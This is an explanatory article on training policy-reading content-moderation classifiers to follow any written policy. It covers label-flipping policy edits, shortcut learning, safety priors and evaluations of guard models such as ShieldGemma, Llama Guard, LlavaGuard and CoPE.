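# Training classifiers to follow any written policy with perturbed and synthetic policies

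## Why might a classifier ignore the policy it is given?

A content policy is a written set of rules for what content a website, app or chatbot allows and prohibits. Each rule, definition or exception is a clause. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's. No human staff can apply such a long document to every post, so platforms hand much of the work to guard models, which are machine-learning models that label content (a post, an image, a chatbot's reply) as allowed or prohibited. Many guard models have one policy built in. A policy-reading classifier instead takes the policy as text along with the content. Its developers intend it to apply any policy a customer supplies, including policies written after it was trained.

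Suppose a video game forum prohibits members from explaining how to cheat, except in the single-player campaign, where cheating doesn't spoil anyone else's game. The policy allows a post explaining a trick for unlimited ammunition in the campaign. If the moderators delete the exception, the policy prohibits the same post. This is a label flip, a change in the correct label for the same content caused by a change in the policy. The post alone isn't enough to determine the correct label, so a classifier has to use the policy.

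A guard model can be scored by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules, and flags 60, of which 40 are real violations. Its precision (P), the share of flagged posts that the policy prohibits, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall (R), the share of prohibited posts that it flags, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its F1, 2PR/(P + R), is 0.73. Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy because prohibited content is rare. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged only 2.7% of them unsafe, so a model that flagged nothing would have been right 97.3% of the time. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged no safe posts in that sample (precision 1.00) but had a recall of 0.12, which gives an F1 of 0.22.

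### A rule inferred and a rule supplied

The traditional way to build a guard model is to have people label thousands of examples under a policy and train on the results. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a model that takes the policy as text, points out that a classifier trained the traditional way "never actually sees" the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. Willner (2026) likewise argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that such classifiers learn what hate speech "looks like", so changing the policy means relabelling the data and retraining, which takes weeks or months. Willner used to run trust and safety at OpenAI and co-founded Zentropi, whose product is built on a policy-reading classifier, so he is not neutral. With a policy-reading classifier, the forum's moderators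 would only have to delete a sentence from the policy.

A classifier can follow a written policy only if it uses the policy text, and including that text in the input doesn't guarantee that it will. ShieldGemma, a family of guard models that Google released in 2024, is an example. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a prompt with up to five parts, in this order: a preamble that casts the model as a policy expert, the user's message between two markers, optionally the chatbot's reply, a guideline describing what is prohibited, and a closing question that asks whether the content violates the guideline. The output starts with "Yes" or "No". Anyone who saw only this prompt would think that ShieldGemma bases its answer on the guideline.

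*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) set aside 10,500 examples for training, most of them synthetic, with labels for six types of harm: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. (It reported results on the first four only.) Each type had its own definition, phrased one way for users' messages and another for chatbots' replies. This is a fixed taxonomy, an unchanging list of harm categories, copied into the prompt. The model needed the guideline to tell whether the question was about hate speech or harassment, but the guideline's title is enough for that. The model could have ignored the details, such as which groups the rule protects and what it exempts, without doing worse in training.

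The model card contains two definitions of hate speech that could be used to test whether a classifier follows the policy it is given. The sample prompt lists eight grounds, including race, religion and caste. The fuller guideline further down adds several more, including veteran status. A message that vilifies military veterans for being veterans therefore violates the second definition but, on a plain reading, not the first. A model that has learned "hate speech" as a category and uses only the policy's title will give the message the same label under both.

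There is only weak evidence that ShieldGemma does better than this. Zeng and colleagues also ran it on a public test set from OpenAI, replacing their own definitions with OpenAI's definitions of eight categories. The middle-sized model reached an F1 of 0.82 at its best threshold, against 0.79 for OpenAI's own moderation service. But they merged the eight answers into a single safe-or-unsafe label, and OpenAI's categories (sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and so on) overlap heavily with the ones ShieldGemma already covered, so a model that ignored the new definitions might have scored about as well. Google warns on the model's download page that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to the description of the safety principles and may perform unpredictably. So the text has some effect on the model's answers, but that doesn't show that the model applies the definitions correctly.

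### The shortcut

The reason a model can get away with this is easiest to see in symbols. Let x be the content, p the policy and y the correct label. Training adjusts the model's predicted probabilities q(y | x, p) so as to minimise the average of −log q(y | x, p), the penalty for putting little probability on the right label. A model that uses both inputs can push this loss down to H(Y | X, P), the uncertainty about the label that remains when both content and policy are known. A model that ignores the policy and learns only P(y | x) can push it down to H(Y | X). The difference,

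I(Y; P | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P),

is the whole reward that training offers for reading the policy, and it can never be larger than H(Y | X). If the content nearly determines the label in the training data, H(Y | X) is close to zero and so is the reward. If every training example comes with the same policy, the reward is exactly zero, however long and careful the policy text may be.

Suppose a training set in which 90% of items keep one label under every policy. A soup recipe is always fine, and a credible death threat never is. The other 10% depend on the policy, and their labels split evenly between allowed and prohibited. A model that never reads the policy can get all of the first group right and half of the second:

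0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This 95% is the policy-blind baseline, the best score a model can reach from the content alone. In terms of loss, the content leaves no uncertainty about items in the first group and one bit about each item in the second, an average of 0.1 bit per item. If half of all the labels are "prohibited", a model starts with one bit of uncertainty per item. The content removes 0.9 bits, and the policy can remove the remaining 0.1 bit. The last 0.1 is probably also the hardest to learn, because the model has to connect a particular clause with a particular detail of the content.

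The 90% is an invented figure, but it may be generous. Most of the 97% of random Bluesky posts that broke no rule would presumably break no other platform's rules either, so pairing random posts with assorted policies would produce very few label flips.

The same model does much worse on balanced matched pairs, in which each piece of content appears twice, once under a policy that allows it and once under a policy that prohibits it. A policy-blind model gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once on every pair. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, and its paired flip score, the share of pairs in which it gets both sides right, is zero. F1 is misleading even on these pairs. A model that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, and that score could be mistaken for that of a mediocre classifier that does use the policy.

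Some real models score almost as if they ignored the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 image-and-policy combinations in which nearly every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored 50.0% accuracy, an F1 of 65.9, and 2.0 out of 100 on a paired measure that gives credit only when a model correctly changes its verdict on the same image as the policy changes. A model that flags every image would get almost exactly the same scores. ShieldGemma 2, the version of ShieldGemma for images, averaged 50.8% accuracy and a paired score of 4.5 over the whole benchmark.

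The same problem occurs outside moderation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to guessing once the shapes moved. Training of this kind picks up any feature that separates the labels in the data, and an ordinary test set, split off at random from the same data, contains the same shortcut. A guard model that relies on a shortcut will therefore still score 95% on a random test split from the 90/10 data. Geirhos and colleagues add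 that simply making a dataset bigger does not remove shortcuts.

Researchers encountered a two-input version of this problem some years ago in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that an interesting version of the task should depend on both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the correct label, for instance by using "not" and "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

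When a policy-blind baseline scores high, a good score proves little about whether a model uses the policy, but the model may still be using it. The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI, for example, scored 86.5% overall and 72.7% on the items that the premise-blind classifier got wrong, so it was clearly using the premise to some extent. Finding out whether a model ignores its policy requires removing the shortcut. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) did this for questions about images by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. Every model in that comparison did significantly worse on the balanced data.

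### Memorised taxonomy and safety prior

A guard model can fail on matched pairs for at least two reasons, which need different fixes. It may have memorised the taxonomy its developers trained it on. Or it may have a safety prior, a learned tendency to label certain content unsafe regardless of the supplied policy. Such a prior would be left over from earlier training that taught the underlying chatbot to avoid harmful material.

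*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) provides the clearest case of memorisation. It used five policies, graded from most permissive to most restrictive. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples under the most permissive policy became an "always-safe" classifier and scored 0% under the other four. Presumably few images broke that policy, so "safe" was usually the correct answer in training. A model fine-tuned under the most restrictive policy lost much of its accuracy under the two most permissive ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Each model erred towards the answer its training policy favoured, and a general aversion to unsafe content could not have produced the always-safe model.

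Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and the general-purpose model from which Meta built it on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, and the general-purpose model had 0.44. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Since the two models share a base, Llama Guard's specialised training is the most likely cause. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because only 27 of the posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so a few different classifications could change F1 considerably.

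The evidence for safety priors is less direct. Willner asserts that even frontier models tend to label content in line with their own safety training, but gives no measurement. Song and colleagues found that strong general-purpose models not fine-tuned on a moderation taxonomy also did poorly on flips, with paired scores of 18.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45.5 for GPT-5.4. A safety prior would explain this, but so would difficulty seeing the relevant detail in an image or following seven category policies at once, as the benchmark requires. On random Bluesky posts, general models given only short label descriptions flagged far more than human annotators did, and detailed rules roughly halved their flagging. This is consistent with a bias towards "unsafe" that explicit rules can partly correct, although vague instructions alone might produce the same pattern.

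A tendency to over-flag does not explain every error. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Zentropi's classifier, tested GPT-4o on harassment policies and measured 100% precision and 17% recall, meaning that the model flagged nothing wrongly but missed 83% of the violations.

Memorisation happens during the guard model's training, so developers can hope to prevent it by varying the policies. A safety prior exists before that training begins. To overcome it, the training data must include alarming content that the policy plainly allows, often enough that the model is regularly penalised for following the prior. One model can have both problems. Zeng and colleagues built ShieldGemma on the version of Gemma 2 that Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so it may have inherited a safety prior as well as memorising a taxonomy.

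### What would count as reading

A classifier follows a policy, roughly speaking, if its label changes when the policy's meaning changes in a way that matters for the content, and stays the same when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test both conditions in language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written policy. They point out that neither test is enough alone, because a judge that ignores the policy passes the wording test and fails the meaning test. Conversely, a model that reacts to every edit, as Google's warning suggests ShieldGemma might, can pass the meaning test but fails the wording test.

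The four judges in their main experiment did use the policy, but not fully reliably. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning, such as moving the exceptions to the front, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the share that changes when a model reruns the identical prompt.

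On the gaming forum, a classifier that reads the policy should give the ammunition post the same label whether the rule prohibits "explaining how to cheat" or "posting instructions for cheating". If the moderators delete the campaign exception, the classifier should change that label to "prohibited" but keep the same label for a post about cheating in online matches.

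## How can a policy be edited so that the correct label changes?

In policy perturbation, a developer changes one thing in an existing policy and works out which posts now get a different label. The gaming forum's rules alone can yield dozens of training policies this way. The table lists the main edits, each with a post whose label it changes.

| Edit | Example | Post whose label flips |
|---|---|---|
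| Delete a clause | Remove "no insults" | "You play like an idiot" becomes allowed |
| Add a clause | Add "no spoilers" | A post that gives away the ending becomes prohibited |
| Narrow a definition | "Cheating" now means using outside software, and no longer includes exploiting bugs | A guide to walking through a wall becomes allowed |
| Widen a definition | "Insults" now includes remarks about a player's skill | "You're terrible at this" becomes prohibited |
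| Add an exception | Allow swearing in quotations from a game | A quoted line with a swear word becomes allowed |
| Remove an exception | Stop allowing cheats for single-player games | The unlimited ammunition trick becomes prohibited |
| Reverse a rule | "Members may post fan art" becomes "members may not post fan art" | A drawing of the main character becomes prohibited |
| Change a threshold | The limit on links in a post goes from three to one | A post with two links becomes prohibited |

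Deleting a prohibition, narrowing its definition or adding an exception can only loosen a policy, so the correct label may change from "prohibited" to "allowed" but never the reverse. Adding a prohibition, widening one or removing an exception can only tighten the policy. Reversals and threshold changes can do either. A developer who only deletes prohibitions will therefore teach the model that alarming content is sometimes allowed, but not that harmless-looking content is sometimes prohibited.

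In recent projects, language models often make the edits. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a model adds, expands or narrows a category in the policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes Ant Group's guard model for text and images, also changes how much evidence or what intent a rule requires, and which rule takes priority. A very small edit can be enough to change the label. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) train guard models to judge the actions of AI agents, and they point out that a failed attempt at an operation can break a rule against attempting it but not a rule against completing it.

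### Edits that leave the label alone

Four other edits should leave the label as it was:

- **Paraphrase:** "no insults" becomes "do not insult other members".
- **Reordering:** the rule on insults moves to the top of the list.
- **Renumbering:** rule 4 becomes rule 7.
- **Adding an irrelevant clause:** the policy gains a rule about profile pictures, and the item to be judged is a text post.

Strictly speaking, adding a rule about profile pictures changes the policy's meaning, because it would change the label of some picture. It preserves only the labels of items it doesn't cover.

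Training, like testing, needs both edits that preserve the policy's meaning and edits that change the correct label. Without label-changing edits, the model can predict the label without using the policy, but if every edit changes the label, it can learn to respond to signs of editing. For example, if every shortened forum policy in the training set comes with the label "allowed", the model can learn to associate short policies with "allowed" regardless of what was removed. To prevent this, the developer has to include shortened policies under which the label stays "prohibited".

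*LPG* (2026) found both failures in existing models. Removing the rule that an item violated did not reliably change the verdict, but shuffling the rules often did. The average consistency of verdicts across orderings ranged from 65.7% to 89.1%, depending on the model. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply rules written by users, lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the order changed.

Renumbering is useful because many guard models output the number of the rule that an item breaks. If rule 3 is about hate speech in every training example, the model can learn to associate "3" with hate speech and ignore the description. *ProGuard* (2025), another project on text and images, therefore shuffles which number goes with which description. Song and colleagues randomise the order of their policies as well as the identifiers, and *GLiGuard* (2026) reshuffles its candidate labels at every training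 step.

These edits are easy to get wrong. A developer who reletters the forum's rules also has to update cross-references such as "exception to rule B", and a summary can drop an exception without anyone noticing. *SingGuard* uses summaries and even bare titles as training policies, and it recomputes every label against the version given to the model. Feng and colleagues make the added clauses harder to dismiss by choosing rules that are relevant to the item but not violated by it. For an advert for a cheat on the forum, that might be a rule against sharing stolen accounts.

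### When does deleting a clause flip a label?

Most policies combine their rules with a logical OR, so that content is prohibited if it breaks at least one of them. Song and colleagues label their images this way. Let V(x, p) be the set of prohibitions in policy p that content x breaks, after allowing for exceptions. The policy prohibits x if V(x, p) has anything in it. Suppose a developer deletes a set of prohibitions D. The label can flip to "allowed" only if

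V(x, p) ⊆ D,

meaning that every clause that prohibits the item has gone. There is one further condition, which is that no catch-all remains to cover the item instead. Deleting an exception has the opposite effect. It flips "allowed" to "prohibited" if the rule that the exception qualified is still there and covers the item, and if no other exception protects it.

Suppose that the forum has four rules:

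- **A.** No selling cheats.
- **B.** No instructions for cheating.
- **C.** Rule B does not apply to single-player games.
- **D.** No insults.

Three members post on a forum. The first gives a tip for unlimited ammunition in an offline, single-player game. The second advertises a cheat for online matches and calls everyone on the forum a pathetic loser. B doesn't apply to the advert because it doesn't explain how the cheat works. The third posts a friendly greeting.

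| Post | Original policy | Without A | Without C | Without A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline cheat tip | Allowed | Allowed | **Prohibited** | Allowed |
| Insulting advert for a cheat | Prohibited (A, D) | Prohibited (D) | Prohibited (A, D) | **Allowed** |
| Friendly greeting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The tip's label flips only if C is deleted, because B then applies to it. The advert breaks A, and it also breaks D by insulting people, so its label flips only if both rules are deleted. The greeting breaks no rule and relies on no exception, so no deletion can change its label. To flip it, the moderators would have to add a rule, such as one against off-topic posts.

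Deleting clauses at random is a poor way to get flips. Keeping or deleting each of four clauses gives 16 policies. Of these, 4 prohibit the tip (those that keep B but not C), 4 allow the advert (those with neither A nor D) and all 16 allow the greeting. The policy-blind baseline is therefore correct on 12 + 12 + 16 = 40 of the 48 combinations, or 83%.

The problem gets worse when an item breaks several rules. If each clause is deleted independently with probability q, an item that breaks k clauses becomes allowed with probability q^k. *GLiGuard* drops each candidate label with probability 0.15. At that rate, both of the rules the advert breaks would be deleted only about 2% of the time.

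A catch-all rule can keep an item prohibited even after a developer deletes every specific rule against it. If the forum also prohibited "anything that spoils the game for others", the advert would arguably still be prohibited without A and D. The original Llama Guard's built-in policy (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) contains a less obvious catch-all called "Criminal Planning", which covers miscellaneous crimes but applies only to items that don't fit any other category. Instructions for making a bomb fall under "Guns & Illegal Weapons". If a developer deletes that category, the instructions no longer fit anywhere else, so "Criminal Planning" starts to cover them. This adds a new member to V, and the correct label is still "unsafe".

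Permissions need similar care because they may or may not override a policy's other rules. One of the five policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* permits all speech, however offensive, but specifies that content must still be removed if it breaks another rule. Its example is a hateful cartoon that includes someone's home address and a call to go there. Another policy's author might intend a permission to override everything else. If the text leaves this ambiguous, an item that one rule permits and another prohibits has no clear correct label, and it's better to leave it out of the training data.

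### A general procedure

1. **Choose content near a boundary.** The tip and the advert are more useful than the greeting, because a plausible edit changes their labels. The training set still needs some greetings, so that the model learns that most edits don't matter to most posts.

2. **Record every clause that applies.** For the advert, that means both A and D. For the tip, it means B and the exception in C. A single category per item isn't enough, because it hides the overlaps that stop a label from flipping.

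3. **Edit the policy.** The edits should include some that loosen it, some that tighten it and some that preserve its meaning.

4. **Relabel the item under the edited policy.** Copying the old label, or assuming that the edit had its intended effect, defeats the purpose. *SingGuard* recomputes the label each time and ends up with all four possibilities: safe items that stay safe or become unsafe, and unsafe items that stay unsafe or become safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* has a model judge the item afresh under the new rules, in a second pass.

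5. **Check for other clauses that still apply.** This includes catch-alls, overlapping rules and remaining exceptions. *YuFeng-XGuard* uses a second model as a judge and discards items on which the two disagree. That should catch careless mistakes, but two models with the same safety prior can agree on the same wrong label, particularly for alarming content that the new policy permits. Song and colleagues avoid this by computing labels with executable rules.

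6. **Balance the labels for each item.** The forum's 16 policies include 4 that prohibit the tip and 12 that allow it, so a developer could keep all 4 and pick 4 of the 12. Balancing only the dataset as a whole doesn't work. Half of its labels could be "prohibited" even though every single post had the same label throughout.

7. **Split training and test data by policy as well as by content.** If the tip appears in training under one policy and in the test under another, the model has already seen half the problem. Feng and colleagues keep related variants on the same side of the split. Song and colleagues use different images for training and testing, and 12 of their 28 test policies are held-out policies.

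Splitting the data by both post and policy leaves fewer combinations for training and testing. If a developer holds out a fifth of the posts and a fifth of the policies, 64% of the combinations are available for training and only 4% have both a new post and a new policy. The other 32% pair a new post with an old policy or an old post with a new policy. They can't be used for training but make good additional tests, because they can show whether new posts or new policies cause the errors. Edited versions of one policy should stay on the same side of the split, since a long policy with one clause missing is nearly the same text.

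### From edited reviews to edited policies

Researchers edited content to keep classifiers from learning shortcuts before anyone edited content policies for that purpose. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. After training on both, it correctly classified 81.7% and 92.0%. When two nearly identical reviews have opposite labels, the model has to learn from the words that differ.

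The method also worked against the hypothesis-only shortcut in natural language inference. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on both the original and revised pairs, it did little better than chance.

Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that rewritten examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust to challenging examples. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found gains on data from new domains but mixed results on familiar data.

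Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the limited effectiveness of such data to a lack of variety in the edits. A model learns to use the features that people changed, but it may fail to learn other equally valid features, and the edits can even strengthen existing spurious correlations. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model make larger and looser edits, which in some settings worked better than edits by hand. Policy edits probably need variety too, since a model trained only on deletions of whole categories is unlikely to learn to read exceptions.

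*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used edits for testing instead. Experts made small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer, and models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate this easily, because choosing edits that change the correct answer more or less requires being able to do the task already.

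Editing the policy avoids part of this difficulty. Once someone has recorded that the advert breaks A and D, they can work out its label under all 16 versions of the forum's policy without reading it again. This only works for deletions. If the moderators redefine "insult", somebody has to read the post again.

For symbol tuning, Wei, Hou and colleagues (*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, 2023) removed the instructions from classification prompts that contained a few worked examples, and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could work out the task only from the examples. They then tested whether the models would follow examples with the ordinary labels swapped, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative".

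Symbol tuning improved accuracy on this test by 26.5 to 34.0 points, depending on model size, but the models started far below chance and on average did not end up significantly above it. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on new tasks with ordinary labels. Training a model to rely on its prompt can evidently weaken its prior knowledge without making it follow the prompt reliably.

Llama Guard applied similar ideas to the policy itself. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 prompts and responses, labelled under six categories of harm, and edited the list of categories during training. In some examples, they dropped a random number of categories that the item didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they dropped all the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. Because categories were missing from unsafe examples as well as safe ones,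 the model could not treat a short policy as a sign of safety.

Some of the new labels may have been wrong, though. The counts for the six categories and for safe items add up to exactly 13,997, so each item apparently had at most one recorded category. If an item broke two rules, removing the recorded one would not have made it safe. Also, a request for help with making a bomb would have become "safe" once the weapons category was removed, even if "Criminal Planning" was still in the prompt. The paper's description of the method includes no check for either problem.

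It is also unclear how much the edits helped, because the main experiments include no version of Llama Guard trained without them. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's moderation test set, on which Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This score summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Giving the model OpenAI's categories raised it from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872. The gain from the categories alone is hard to interpret because it is small and Llama Guard's policy overlaps with OpenAI's. The same problem affects ShieldGemma's score on this test set.

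Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) did something similar for images in *LlavaGuard*. They took images that violated a category, added a statement to the policy that the category was "non-violating", and changed the label to "safe". In other examples, they exempted up to three categories that the image didn't violate, and kept the label. Of their 5,466 examples, 2,224 used edited policies.

Explicitly permitting a category of content is clearer than leaving the category out of the policy, but the correct label may stay the same if the content also violates another category. LlavaGuard's default policy has separate categories for sexual content and nudity, and a sexually explicit photograph will often violate both. Permitting only sexual content should not make such a photograph safe.

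Helff and colleagues also tested their models on edited policies. Their published scores imply that the larger model got about 89% of these items right. But the correct answer was always "safe", because each item was an unsafe image whose category the edited policy permitted, so a model could score well by rarely answering "unsafe". The image version of Llama Guard 3 detected only 0.56% of unsafe images under the ordinary policy, yet the same calculation gives it a score of about 100% on the edited policies. Helff and colleagues partly correct for this by averaging the score with ordinary accuracy, but all their label changes still go from "unsafe" to "safe".

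Llama Guard's training has the same limitation. In both projects, the label-changing edits switch off whole categories, so they never make a harmless item prohibited or require the model to notice a change within a definition. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that LlavaGuard's fixed set of categories leaves the model unable to recognise new kinds of harm. *ProGuard* still relies on removing and shuffling categories, although it also varies how finely the policy divides them. *YuFeng-XGuard* and *SingGuard* go further by widening rules and inventing new ones. Some of *SingGuard*'s invented rules, such as a ban on certain behaviour in a sports setting, fall outside its usual categories of harm.

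## What does training on contradictory versions of a policy achieve?

Llama Guard and LlavaGuard were trained on policies with whole categories switched off, while CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) was trained on policies that differ on what a category covers. Chakrabarti and colleagues call their method Contradictory Example Training. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label. The labels are consistent within a policy, but the same post often has different labels under different policies. The researchers argue that a model can't do well on such data by learning what hate speech usually looks like, and conclude that the method produces "true policy interpretation rather than policy memorization".

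### Building the policies

The policies cover seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which here means only incivility towards other people in the conversation. For each subject, the team wrote a "seed" policy of moderate strictness, because such policies tend to have many rules and exceptions to edit. They then made four variants of each seed, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding, removing, widening or narrowing its prohibitions and exceptions. Each variant had to be worded differently from the others.

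For some subjects, the team also made three to five slightly edited versions of each of the five policies, for example by dropping one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. This time they left the rest of the text unchanged, so that the model would have to detect the edit. This gave them about 15 to 25 policies per subject, which they applied to the same posts.

On the gaming forum, a permissive version of the rule against insults might prohibit only slurs, and a strict one might prohibit any unkind remark about a player's skill. A small edit might stop the rule from protecting moderators.

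Chakrabarti and colleagues don't give the total number of policies. Seven subjects with five policies each make 35, and the small edits could bring the total to between 50 and 200. The developer's model card, *CoPE-A*, lists about 60,000 training labels, so the average policy probably had between 300 and 1,200 labels.

The team used this data to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The result, CoPE-A-9B, reads a policy and a post and outputs a single token, 1 if the post matches the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't. The team estimates that the model is about 1% of the size of a frontier model. It takes less than 200 milliseconds per post on a data-centre GPU.

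### Why the policies have to be clear

The method needs policies that different people would apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues set the bar at an F1 of 0.9 between independent readers. To calculate this, one treats the first reader's labels as correct and scores the second reader against them. (It doesn't matter who goes first, because swapping the readers only swaps precision and recall.)

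A vague policy would again let a model learn to label content without using the policy. If a policy prohibits "offensive content about protected groups", a labeller has to decide what is offensive, and will probably decide much the same way under every version of the policy. The model can then learn the labels from common ideas about offensiveness. A policy that defines violence and lists the groups it protects leaves less to the labeller's judgement. It is most useful for training when the definition or the list is unusual, because common ideas then give the wrong answer.

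The method's drawback is that it leaves out some rules that real platforms need, because the team avoided any criterion that depends on whether a claim is true or on what its author intended. Intent appears to be one of the harder things for language models to judge. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had GPT-5.2 apply single criteria to 20,000 online comments. It caught 94% of the comments that broke a rule about offensive wording, but only 33% of those that broke a rule about harmful intent. (The correct labels came from another model's ratings, so these numbers are approximate.) CoPE's results are therefore little evidence of how well it would apply rules that depend on truth or intent.

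### Binocular Labeling

Having people label every post under every policy would have taken too long. The team instead used a procedure that they call Binocular Labeling, in which a machine labels each post twice and people look at the disagreements:

1. The team writes a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in words as different as possible, keeping the meaning, format and length. The team tidies up the result.
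3. SafetyKit, an automated labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions.
4. People set aside the posts on which the two labels match. They review the rest and keep whichever label is more faithful to the original policy.
5. The team clarifies the policy, using the disagreements and SafetyKit's explanations of its labels.
6. The team repeats the cycle with the clarified policy until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9. People then correct the remaining discrepancies.

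Suppose the forum's rule is "no insults" and the model rewrites it as "do not demean other members". SafetyKit might allow "You're terrible at this" under the original and prohibit it under the rewrite. The moderators can see from the difference that their rule is unclear about remarks on a player's skill, and they can add a sentence to settle it.

This procedure doesn't catch a mistake that SafetyKit makes in both passes. Suppose it labels 1,000 posts twice, gives 950 of them the same label both times, and people correctly settle the other 50. If 60 of the 950 matching labels are wrong, 6% of the final labels are wrong even though the two passes agree on 95% of the posts. A safety prior in GPT-4 would produce this kind of error on alarming posts that a permissive policy allows.

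The small edits carry a similar risk. SafetyKit relabelled the posts under each edited policy, and people reviewed the labels that changed. If SafetyKit overlooked an edit, the label stayed the same and presumably nobody reviewed it.

The method calls for 0.9 agreement between people, but the team measured agreement between two passes of the same system and reported no figure for human agreement. Step 5 may even widen the gap between human and machine agreement. Its stated goal is a text that SafetyKit can interpret more accurately, and pursuing it could make a policy clearer to GPT-4 without making it clearer to people.

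### The results

The team set aside randomly selected posts and policy variants for testing. They also tested on Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the project. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with a dash where they reported none.

| Test | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma-9B | LlamaGuard3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 | 73 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – | 49 |
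| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | – | 50 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 74 |

CoPE-A matched or beat GPT-4o on every test, which is a strong result for a model that runs on a single consumer GPU. Its lead on hate speech is less clear than it looks, because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o had higher precision (97% against 89%) and CoPE-A had higher recall (93% against 78%), so a platform that worries more about wrongly removing posts might prefer GPT-4o. CoPE-A did worst on harassment, and the team doesn't know whether harassment is harder to classify or its labels are less consistent.

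The paper has no results tables for violent threats or drug sales, although it describes an evaluation across all seven subjects.

CoPE-A also had an advantage on the team's own test sets, whose labels appear to come from the same procedure as the training labels. If SafetyKit tends to label sarcasm as harassment, for example, CoPE-A could have learned to do the same in training and been marked correct for it in the test. GPT-4o had no chance to learn from those training labels, although it may share some of SafetyKit's tendencies because it is related to GPT-4.

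### Is the model interpreting the policy?

Ethos should not give CoPE-A this advantage. CoPE-A led ShieldGemma by 11 points and LlamaGuard3 by 17 on the team's own hate speech test, but by only 2 points and 1 point on Ethos. Both of those models have fixed taxonomies, so a classifier evidently doesn't need to follow Ethos's definition of hate speech closely to score above 80%. That makes CoPE-A's score weaker evidence of "strong generalization to unseen policy specifications", which Chakrabarti and colleagues infer from it because Ethos's definition differs from theirs.

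The gap may have been larger on the team's own test because the policies there contradict one another, which should favor a classifier that can follow them. But CoPE-A's familiarity with the labels would also widen the gap, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

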